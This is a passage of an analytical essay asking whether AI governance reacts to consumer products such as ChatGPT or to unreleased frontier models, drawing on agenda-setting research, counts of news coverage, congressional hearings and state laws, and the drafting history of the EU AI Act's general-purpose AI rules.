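# Does AI governance follow visible consumer products or frontier capabilities?

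## The claim and how it can be tested

AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, official institutions and voluntary commitments that shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Legislators and regulators have limited time, so they must choose which AI systems and risks to examine. Critics often argue that they choose by visibility, reacting to consumer products (AI services that ordinary people can use directly, such as chat apps) and overlooking more capable systems that companies keep to themselves or sell only to professionals.

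The argument is about governance attention, which is the time and action that public bodies give an issue through hearings, speeches, inquiries, bills, laws and orders. This attention depends partly on salience, or how prominent the issue is to the public, the press or policymakers at a given time. Agenda setting is political scientists' term for the process by which some issues, and not others, come before government.

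### The hidden frontier

Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney put the claim most strongly in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They wrote that policymakers were debating "chatbots, deepfakes, and other more visible concerns" while the real frontier of AI was developing out of public view.

Acharya and Delaney have good evidence that such a frontier exists. Companies keep the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in-house for months before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay in-house for months more. Acharya and Delaney expect the gap to grow, because a system that can do the work of engineers and researchers may be worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product. They also argue that the dangers start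 inside the company. Internal models are the first to gain skills useful for hacking or bioweapon design, thieves and saboteurs have reason to target them, and a fault in a model that helps build its successor could pass to the successor.

The essay asserts the other half of the claim, about where policymakers look, without counting hearings or bills. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had made a similar point a few months earlier, warning of a "serious blind spot" if policymakers were slow to extend their focus beyond released systems, but it did not measure policymakers' attention either.

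Part of the claim is also true by definition, since no legislator can respond to a particular model that its developer has told nobody about. The version worth testing is that governments keep focusing on consumer products even after they learn of something more capable from an announcement, a paper or a leak. This is not always true, because one month after the essay appeared, California enacted a law on frontier models, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025). The law requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, although Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find gaps in its coverage. How often and how quickly governments look beyond consumer products is still an open question.

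### Frontier models, release and internal deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. Legal definitions must be more precise, and SB 53's covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The legal and everyday meanings can diverge because the threshold stays fixed until it is amended, while the most capable models keep improving.

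Release, also called external deployment, means making a model available to customers or the public. These audiences can differ widely. Many professionals may pay for a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little supervision) that most voters have never seen. Some outside access does not count as release. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment.

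Internal deployment is the operational use of a model only within the company that developed it. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development because the system is already doing useful work, such as writing the company's software. A research-only capability is an ability shown by a system that outsiders cannot use and know about only from a paper, an announcement or a leak. One model can fit both descriptions. OpenAI's mathematics model had a research-only capability in August 2025, and outsiders could not reliably find out whether the company's staff were also using it in their daily work.

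The main reason to expect the claim to hold is that releasing a system lets outsiders learn about it through user reports, tests by independent researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these, so the public learns about it only when the company chooses to disclose information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups the information that developers could supply under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

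### How matters reach a government's agenda

Research on agenda setting is decades older than the dispute about AI, and much of it comes from studies of American government. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention; the policy stream, of proposed solutions; and the politics stream, of the national mood, the preferences of interest groups and the partisan makeup of government (summarized in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch, so a solution has to be ready beforehand.

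American crime policy in the late 1960s is an example of a window opening. Crime was rising, and many cities had experienced disorder. The Johnson administration had started grant programs to help state and local governments prevent crime. Press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem all rose sharply at the same time. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972 (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*).

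A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves a matter up the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues adopt, adds that the event is fairly rare, causes harm or reveals possible harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Many disasters have no such effect, and school shootings often draw attention without changing the law. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event.

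Anthony Downs focused more on what happens to attention afterwards. His issue-attention cycle, published in 1972 with the environment as its example, has five stages: a problem exists but the public pays little attention; people discover it with alarm and enthusiasm; they realize what progress would cost; interest declines; and the problem enters a "post-problem" stage. Downs worked from his own perception, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in records of 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Their environment category has no entries before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982. They found peaks in almost every policy area, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity did not return to its earlier level afterwards, as governments tend to keep the offices created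 during a burst of public interest. In the areas with enough data on both sides of a peak, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium describes long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. Small communities of specialists handle most issues, most of the time, out of public view. Many of these communities can work at once, but Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at a time. A burst comes when an issue moves from the specialists to Congress and the president, usually because people have begun to see it differently. For example, specialists handled civilian nuclear power while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. That arrangement began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

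These theories allow more than one answer about AI. A popular app could start a burst, but so could an accident. Specialists may also be working on unreleased models all along, producing little that the public would notice.

### Four explanations

If consumer products drive government attention, government action should cluster after the public gets access and be strongest for the products with the most users. A professional tool or an unreleased model should draw little action, however capable it is. The mechanism is plausible enough, since constituents complain about products they use and reporters write about products they can try.

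If governance followed visible harm instead, a product might have millions of users for years without much official interest, until a death, a fraud or a scandal brought hearings within weeks. The harm would not have to come from a consumer product. Acharya and Delaney recall how the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned opinion against nuclear power and led to very strict regulation, and they fear that an AI-related disaster could do the same. Their comparison fits this explanation better than it fits their main claim, because nuclear reactors were never a consumer product.

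Knowing that a capability exists may also be enough to prompt a governance response. If so, an announcement, a research paper or a leak should bring a response whether or not a release follows. Governance would then depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, because capabilities that stayed secret would go unaddressed.

The last possibility is that experts and officials act before the public notices anything. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides evidence for this from the years before ChatGPT. Schiff coded 63 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had selected as its key strategic texts. Forty mentioned at least one focusing event related to topics such as military competition, industry adoption or technical progress, while only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Schiff counted nearly 96% of the focusing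 events in the documents as the first type, even though the press had by then covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. Most of the concrete recommendations for participation named experts from industry or government.

This is fairly strong evidence against visible harm as the driver in that period, at least in the executive branch, which produced most of the documents. Schiff did not study legislative hearings, and acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators or public opinion without appearing much in agency papers. The results also fit the disclosure explanation, since the dominant categories included technical advances and game-playing milestones, some of which the public could read about but not use.

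### Four dates

Four dates for each AI capability help distinguish these explanations: when it first existed, when someone disclosed it, when the public could first use it, and when government first acted.

The date of existence is the hardest to establish, because the developer usually controls the record. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Disclosure means the first announcement, paper or leak from which outsiders could learn of the capability. A capability may never reach public use, and a professional tool may reach it well after gaining its first paying customers. Government action means the first hearing, speech, inquiry, bill, law or order from a public body about the capability or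 the system that has it.

| Explanation | When government should first act | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Soon after public use begins | Prompt action on a model that the public cannot use |
| Visible harm | Soon after an injury or loss becomes known, however old the system is | Prompt action on a capability that has hurt nobody |
| Public disclosure | Soon after the announcement, paper or leak | Long silence after disclosure, ending only with release |
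| Experts and officials | Before disclosure, or before the press and public take notice | Officials who knew early but waited for public pressure |

Between a capability's existence and its disclosure, only insiders and the people they brief can act on it. Government action in that interval therefore suggests that experts and officials prompted it. The longer the interval between disclosure and public use, the easier it is to distinguish the product explanation from the disclosure explanation. Acharya and Delaney call the whole period between a capability's appearance inside a company and its release an "adaptation buffer", in which, for example, security firms could find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same tools. A long delay between public use and government action suggests that something other than availability prompted officials to act. Testing whether that was harm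 also requires the date the harm became known, which is not one of the four dates.

The comparison should also include capabilities that no government has acted on, because leaving them out would make every explanation look better than it is.

### Problems of interpretation

Companies tend to launch a product when they have a better model to put in it, so a new product, a new disclosure and a new level of capability may all arrive on the same day. If hearings follow, any of the three could be the cause. The most informative cases are therefore those where a product became popular without a major technical advance, or where an advance came without a product.

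Judging by Peters and Hogwood's figures, official bodies also outlast the events that created them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models for national security risks before release, as Acharya and Delaney themselves mention. An office created because of public excitement about a chatbot may later notice an unreleased model. That would be expert initiative, but a consumer product might still be its original cause. There is also a bias in the other direction, because confidential briefings leave no public record and the date of first action can therefore make officials look slower than they were.

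Finally, press coverage, speeches and laws are different outcomes and need not have the same cause. Baumgartner and colleagues include a study by Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson that compares what Americans called the country's most important problem with what government did, topic by topic, over roughly the second half of the twentieth century. The average correlation across topics (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation) was 0.37 for the president's State of the Union speeches, 0.32 for congressional hearings, 0.30 for both bills and *New York Times* stories, 0.14 for executive orders and 0.13 for statutes. Speeches and hearings are easy to arrange, while many people can block a statute. A popular product might therefore lead to a hearing within weeks but have no visible effect on the law.

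The correlation between public priorities and congressional hearings also varied widely by topic, from 0.81 for economic policy to zero for science and technology, perhaps because few Americans ever named science and technology as the country's main problem. This older record gives no reason to assume that Congress takes its technology agenda from the public, though AI may be different now that so many people use it.

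## What counts of news stories, hearings and bills show

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, news coverage of AI rose about sixfold, and the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose about sevenfold. American states have since passed many more laws on chatbots than on frontier models. These figures fit the idea that consumer products drive governance attention, but the subjects of the articles, hearings and laws fit it less closely.

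### News coverage

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found that average monthly coverage of AI rose from 132 articles before ChatGPT's launch to 842 after it. They used Google to search 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian) for articles on AI, ChatGPT and machine learning over the twelve months centered on the launch. After removing duplicates and articles that never mentioned AI in the text, they had 5,846.

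The paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold, but a rise from 132 to 842 is about 6.4-fold, and the body of the paper gives "more than 6 times". Coverage grew about tenfold on the Indian sites but only tripled on BuzzFeed, and Fox News had published almost nothing on AI before the launch. Even sixfold may be somewhat high, because Google may favor recent articles and the researchers could not tell whether this affected their sample. They also excluded subscription sites such as the *New York Times*, which may matter more to policymakers than the free sites do.

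On most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the articles after the launch mentioned ChatGPT. At least a quarter, or about 210 articles a month, did not mention it, and that is more than the monthly total of all AI articles before the launch. A popular product may therefore have drawn reporters to the rest of the field, although Ryazanov and colleagues did not try to establish cause and effect.

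After the launch, sentences about danger in news coverage were also more likely to present AI as the source. Two people separately coded 400 of these sentences, half from before the launch and half from after, and both found that the share blaming AI roughly doubled, from about a third to about two thirds. Part of the increase came from particular uses, such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats, which reporters can write about without a consumer product, also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

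News coverage of AI had surged before. Ryazanov and colleagues review earlier research showing that it began to climb between 2014 and 2016. One study they review found that about 40% of all mentions from 1991 to 2018 came in the final year. Voice assistants were already on sale by then, but there was no product comparable to ChatGPT.

*OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), a research summary from Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, breaks down 2025 news coverage by product. It covers 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the coverage, the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI in 19%, Google's Gemini in 11% and Anthropic's Claude in 4%.

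This is good evidence that one consumer product dominates the press. It is weaker evidence of what the articles were about, since a story about office jobs may mention ChatGPT only as an example. When Carma sorted the coverage by use, automation and operational efficiency came first with 25%, followed by decision support and analytics with 19%. Customer service and personal assistants had 13%. DeepSeek's share is also hard to interpret, because the company attracted bans and geopolitical scrutiny as well as users.

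### Which harms reach the press

If visible harm drives governance, the kinds of harm that reporters cover should matter more than the number of articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. After checking a language model's work against examples they had labeled by hand, they used it to pick out the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into seven categories of risk. The model found 36,793 negative effects in 12,385 articles.

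In the American articles, the largest category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as inequality, at 37.3%. Malicious use followed at 31.1%, then discrimination and toxic content at 20.2%, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems at 20.0%. One article can count in several categories. The system-safety category is the closest to frontier capabilities, but it is very broad. Within it, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about systems that were unreliable or had weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about capabilities that could cause mass harm or human extinction.

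Human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use, received the least coverage of any category, appearing in 9.3% of articles across the six countries. Many of the dangers of companion chatbots (AI systems that act as a friend or partner) belong in this category, yet by 2026 these chatbots were the most active subject of state AI legislation. The volume of press coverage up to 2024 would therefore have been a poor guide to what legislators did next. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics, dates lawmakers' renewed scrutiny to August 2025, after a widely reported teenage suicide linked to an AI companion, so this one case may have influenced lawmakers more than years of routine coverage did.

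Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 (17.5%) of the 178,172 articles on their list because the others had disappeared or required payment or registration. Their results, like those of the study of ChatGPT's launch, reflect free news more than the newspapers that officials are likely to read.

Other counts are meant to track harm continuously. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of news reports about AI incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The share of coverage grew for some themes, shrank for some, and rose and fell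 for others.

The number of AI incidents and hazards recorded from the news is rising quickly. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew from about 18,579 entries in late October 2026 to about 19,565 at the start of December, an increase of almost 1,000 in six weeks. The average in 2025 was about 330 a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. But AI news of every kind has grown too. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the same monitor, describes the share as stable. Either way, the rising total does not show that the press has become more interested in harm.

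Some of the monitor's other entries are surprising. In October 2026, AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The monitor lists this discovery at least twice, once as a hazard and once as an incident, even though the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that groups articles about the same event. It also lists a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses as a hazard.

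The AI Incident Database, a separate collection that relies on public submissions, has also grown. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that its incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Deepfake scams remained prominent in early 2026, but the AI Incident Database (2026) also noted "a pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents", meaning incidents with AI that carries out tasks by itself. Many agents are professional tools, so this suggests that the press will cover such tools when something goes wrong. However, the date of an entry doesn't reliably show when that coverage began. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 additions between May and July 2026 and warns that the delay between an event and its entry varies considerably.

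### Congress and federal agencies

Stanford HAI measures congressional attention by the number of witnesses at hearings on AI. It counted 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The timing fits the consumer-product explanation well, since the jump came in the first full year after ChatGPT's launch.

The subjects of the hearings fit the consumer-product explanation less well. Between 2017 and 2025, the two subjects with the most witnesses were general AI governance, with 113, and national security and defense, with 74. In the House of Representatives, 49 witnesses spoke on national security and 36 on finance and economic policy, but only 20 on user risks, rights and protections, the subject closest to consumer protection. ChatGPT may have prompted committees to hold hearings on AI that then dealt with much broader questions. The subject totals cannot confirm this because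 they combine all nine years, which hides any change in the mix after 2022. A hearing spent almost entirely on chatbots could also be classified as "general AI governance".

Counting witnesses gives a hearing with eight witnesses twice the weight of a hearing with four, however long each lasts. The witnesses' affiliations may matter more than their number. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. People who may know about unreleased models therefore appear before Congress more often, but the figures do not show whether anyone asked them about such models.

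Federal agencies and the White House have also issued more AI regulations. Stanford HAI counts one in 2016 and 58 in 2025, including 28 from the Executive Office of the President. The seven 2025 measures it describes in detail deal with matters such as data centers, exports, education and the transfer of sensitive data abroad, and none is aimed at a consumer AI product. One, which the Trump administration later rescinded, extended export controls to the unpublished weights (the learned numerical values) of certain advanced models. Stanford HAI chose these seven as highlights, so they may not be typical. The federal AI statute it highlights for the same year, the Take It Down Act, is about intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. In 2025, then, the executive branch often worked on the infrastructure behind frontier models, while the best-known new statute responded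 to a harm that the public could easily see.

### State laws

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. Stanford HAI counts fewer than 10 state laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, including only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 for 2025, plus 37 on data centers. Brennen directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which publishes a full-year count each December.

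By July 1, 2026, the center had counted 109 new AI laws, compared with 121 at the same point in 2025. States added 38 more in the second half of 2025. If they did the same in 2026, the year would end with about 147, slightly fewer than the year before. This projection is rough, partly because California, which passed more AI laws than any other state in 2025, was still in session in July.

Companion chatbots were the most active area in the first half of 2026, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, similarly reports close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, with at least a dozen becoming law. Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in total, so chatbots account for only about one in fifteen.

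They account for a larger share of the laws that passed, but still only 14 of 109 (13%). Many of the other laws regulate AI that companies use to make decisions about people. At least six restrict its use by health insurers, and others limit systems that change the prices customers pay. A patient whose insurer uses AI to deny a claim may never see the system, let alone choose to use it. These laws show that legislators can respond to AI outside consumer apps, as long as its effects reach voters.

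The contrast with frontier models is much sharper:

| | Companion chatbots | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| States that passed laws in 2025 | California and New York | California and New York |
| Bills in 2026 | More than 100 | Similar bills in a handful of states |
| New laws by July 1, 2026 | 14 | Whistleblower protections in Connecticut; a broader Illinois bill had passed the legislature |

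Engine counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier safety law, while Brennen, writing in July, describes it as about to become one. The difference hardly affects the comparison. At the end of 2025, the same two states had laws on both subjects, and the large gap opened in 2026.

Legislators may have chosen chatbots over frontier models for reasons other than visibility. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome ones. It exempted certain subjects, including child safety, which gave legislators who wanted to pass an AI law in 2026 a good reason to focus on chatbots. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced the choice of subjects, although child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway. Party politics also mattered.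 Eight of the 14 chatbot laws came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control, while frontier regulation has advanced mainly in Democratic states.

### One law or fourteen

Even a correct count of laws can give the wrong impression of how much regulation exists. Suppose that five companies build nearly all frontier models and that California's frontier law, SB 53, covers all five. (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there.) If fourteen more states copied SB 53 word for word, there would be fifteen laws, but they would still cover the same five companies. A developer that had already written a plan for managing catastrophic risks would have little more to do.

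Chatbot laws work differently because each state is mainly protecting its own residents. A teenager in Georgia cannot rely on a law in Oregon, so the protection spreads as more states pass similar laws. Brennen finds that most of the 14 new laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025. Much of the total therefore consists of the same duties repeated in more states. Exceptions include a Tennessee law that, according to Engine, makes it a felony to train AI for certain kinds of emotional support.

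How much this weakens the case for the consumer-product explanation depends on what the count is meant to measure. The 14 laws are reasonable evidence of governance attention, because each took up a legislature's time, but they are poor evidence that chatbot companies face fourteen times as much regulation as frontier developers. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because one major law can have more effect than dozens of narrow ones.

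Legislative counts also leave out decisions that require no new law. Brennen notes that the Trump administration had recently restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds. Those decisions immediately affected frontier developers but did not increase the number of bills or statutes.

### Whether public attention moves policymakers

Consumer products can drive governance only if public interest influences policymakers. Schiff (2024) tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, a separate study from the one on federal strategy documents. Schiff used weekly counts from 2017 to 2019, covering 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

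In simplified form, the main model is:

Congress's tweets in week t = a + b × public tweets in week t + e

The number b is the effect of interest, and e is what the public's tweets don't explain. Each week's activity tends to resemble the previous week's, so Schiff modeled how e changes over time. This reduces the risk of concluding that one trend influenced another when both were simply rising.

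When public tweets rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), Congress posted 1.49 more tweets about AI in the same week, a 22.4% increase over the weekly average of 6.66. The equivalent effect of Congress on the public was only 2.4%. An increase in *New York Times* coverage went with 13.1% more tweets from Congress. Schiff then predicted each group's activity from that of all three groups in the previous two weeks. The public still appeared to lead Congress, and public tweets explained 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention.

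The result depended on the topic. Public tweets about innovation and the economy predicted 20.2% more tweets from Congress on the same topic. The estimates for ethics (13.1%) and competition with other countries (3.7%) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ethics estimate is not small, though, and Congress's roughly two tweets a week on the subject may have been too few to detect a real effect.

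Congress's growing interest in ethics is harder to attribute to the public. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost zero to about half, while the share of public tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably picked up the subject from another group that already discussed it often, such as specialists or the press.

These results show that, years before ChatGPT, public interest in AI could precede congressional interest, but not that public interest caused it. A news event could make both groups tweet more in the same week, and people who use the hashtag #AI are unlikely to be typical voters. Schiff also notes that an earlier study of 100 policy topics found that the general public did not lead Congress. Tweeting takes almost no effort, so public influence over what members of Congress tweet may not extend to hearings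 or laws.

Experts were more prominent in a study of Swedish newspapers. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading papers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organizations 10. People from business and academia wrote the other four together. None of the politicians wrote about long-term or existential risk.

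The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the product and expert explanations may both be partly right. The chatbot's popularity made newspapers want articles about AI, and academics supplied them. Some academics wrote about systems that did not exist yet. In one of the best-known examples, an open letter from March 2023, AI researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful language models. The Swedish physicist Max Tegmark initiated the letter. Ryazanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in English-language news, where references to leaders and people's statements became more common after ChatGPT's launch.

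Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and their sample of 74 articles is small. They do not compare AI with another subject, such as energy, so academics may just write a lot of opinion pieces whatever the subject. Swedish politicians may have been active on AI elsewhere while publishing little in newspapers, and the European Union was making much of the relevant law. The study is therefore better evidence of who led the newspaper debate than of who influenced legislation.

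### Unreleased models in the data

None of these datasets records whether the AI system under discussion had been released. Stanford HAI sorts congressional witnesses into 12 subjects, and Allaham and colleagues sort press coverage into seven kinds of risk, but neither has a category for internal deployment. Carma's product ranking includes only AI that the public could already use.

The OECD monitor comes closest to tracking AI used inside the companies that develop it, because it labels many entries by business function, including research and development. On October 22, 2026, however, the monitor gave that label to a demonstration of a humanoid robot, a boom in cryptocurrency games and the Goldman Sachs jobs forecast. Someone looking for AI companies' internal uses would have to read the entries one by one.

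Counts of news stories, hearings and bills would probably miss most of what matters. OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that its monitor starts from press reports because many incidents never become public, and that published cases are probably a small share of all incidents. The problem is likely worse for internal systems, which have no outside users. The nonprofit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to the Anti-Corruption Report. Such reports could include attacks on unreleased models, but they would measure incidents, not the attention officials gave them.

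These counts have no category for unreleased models, so they can't show that governments ignore them. A hearing about a leaked model would probably fall under general AI governance or national security, the two largest subjects in the congressional data. A proper count would require reading the hearing transcripts, speeches and bills and recording whether each system they discuss was available to the public at the time. Until someone does that, the dates in individual cases are better evidence.

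## ChatGPT and European rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act makes a good first case because legislators were already working on it when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission proposed the law 19 months before the launch, and negotiators agreed on it a year after the launch. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI (AI that can perform many different tasks), but the final law imposes a set of duties on the companies that build it. The drafts in between show how much of that change came before the launch.

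The Council of the EU and the European Parliament must both agree on most EU laws. The Council represents national governments, which take six-month turns holding its presidency and redrafting proposals. Voters elect the Parliament directly. Once each has a position, the two negotiate a final text with the Commission.

### A law about uses

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a May 2020 paper and opened the model to selected developers the next month. It could translate, answer questions and write passable prose, but few people outside the technology industry tried it.

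On April 21, 2021, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* to address "risks of specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels. Software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). A language model can do either job, so its risk level depended on how a customer used it.

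Outside groups noticed the problem within months. The Commission's public consultation closed on August 6, 2021 with 304 submissions, according to the *Timeline of Developments* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute had finished its own submission, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), two days earlier. Uuk, who runs its European policy work, recalls the institute and others warning that the proposal did not address models that cut across its high-risk categories.

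The institute cited bias in GPT-3 as part of its evidence. The model often wrote sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder, according to a literature note on the paper, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*. The warning came more than a year before the public had a popular chatbot, and it drew on a model that specialists had already tested and written about.

### The Slovenian text of November 2021

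Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021. On November 29 it circulated a partial redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which added a title on general-purpose AI. Commentators still disagree about the title's effect. The digital policy group Open Future treats it as an exclusion in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* gives the same interpretation. Uuk describes it as "the earliest hint" of a gap in the law and credits Slovenia with suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment.

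Article 52a excluded general-purpose systems from the regulation unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose, in which case the duties fell on that person. Under its wording, placing a general-purpose system on the market, putting it into service or using it "shall not, by themselves only, make those systems subject to the provisions" of the regulation. If a recruitment firm had built GPT-3 into software for ranking job applicants, the firm would have counted as the provider. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law) asked the original developer only to "cooperate, as appropriate".

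A Council of the EU progress report from a week earlier gives as a reason for this that the developer of a general-purpose system might have little or no influence over whether the companies using it complied with the law. That is a reasonable concern about fairness, but acting on it left nobody responsible for problems in the model itself, such as the bias that the Future of Life Institute had described.

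Uuk is right that this was the first draft to give general-purpose AI its own category. But the category existed mainly to exempt developers from the law, so Slovenia in effect turned an accidental gap into a deliberate one. It is also unclear whether language models prompted the change. The recital's examples of general-purpose functions were image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. That description fits ordinary speech-recognition software as well as GPT-3.

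### Duties for developers before ChatGPT

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. Its text of May 13, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, which would regulate general-purpose systems based on how customers could use them rather than how a customer actually did. Systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", or as components of them, would have to meet several of the requirements for high-risk AI, including those on risk management and technical documentation.

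The French text also made two large exceptions to these duties, for small and medium-sized companies and for larger developers that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in their instructions.

The people who wanted stricter rules based their case on research announcements and developer tools rather than consumer products. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited OpenAI's page on apps built with GPT-3, as well as Gopher, a language model that Google's AI company DeepMind had described but not released. The institute argued that companies could apply such software to new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts" (quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI*, 2022). In June, Shrishak and Uuk's opinion article *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) opened with a language model that Meta had just given to researchers.

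Member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Czech presidency's text of the Council's position on November 18, 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's launch. They agreed to send it to ministers "without any changes", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). ChatGPT is therefore very unlikely to have affected its wording, even though ministers adopted it on December 6, six days after the launch. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, an investigation by a campaign group that monitors lobbying, uses the adoption date when it places the position "just after the launch of ChatGPT".

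The Czech text kept the French approach but postponed its effect. General-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses would have to comply only "as from the date of application of the implementing acts". The Commission would write these detailed rules within 18 months of the law's entry into force, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Member states would keep "the final say" on how the requirements applied. A developer could still avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

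Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that the Council postponed the hard questions is fair. The Council's text also did not distinguish the most capable models from a translation tool, since both counted as general-purpose systems.

Another part of the same text made visibility a formal consideration. When deciding whether to add a new use to the high-risk list, the Commission would have to consider how far a system "has been used or is likely to be used" and whether its use "has already caused harm". It would also have to consider potential harm, so a new or little-known system could still qualify, but the case would be much easier to make for a widely used system with a record of injuries.

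### Parliament after the launch

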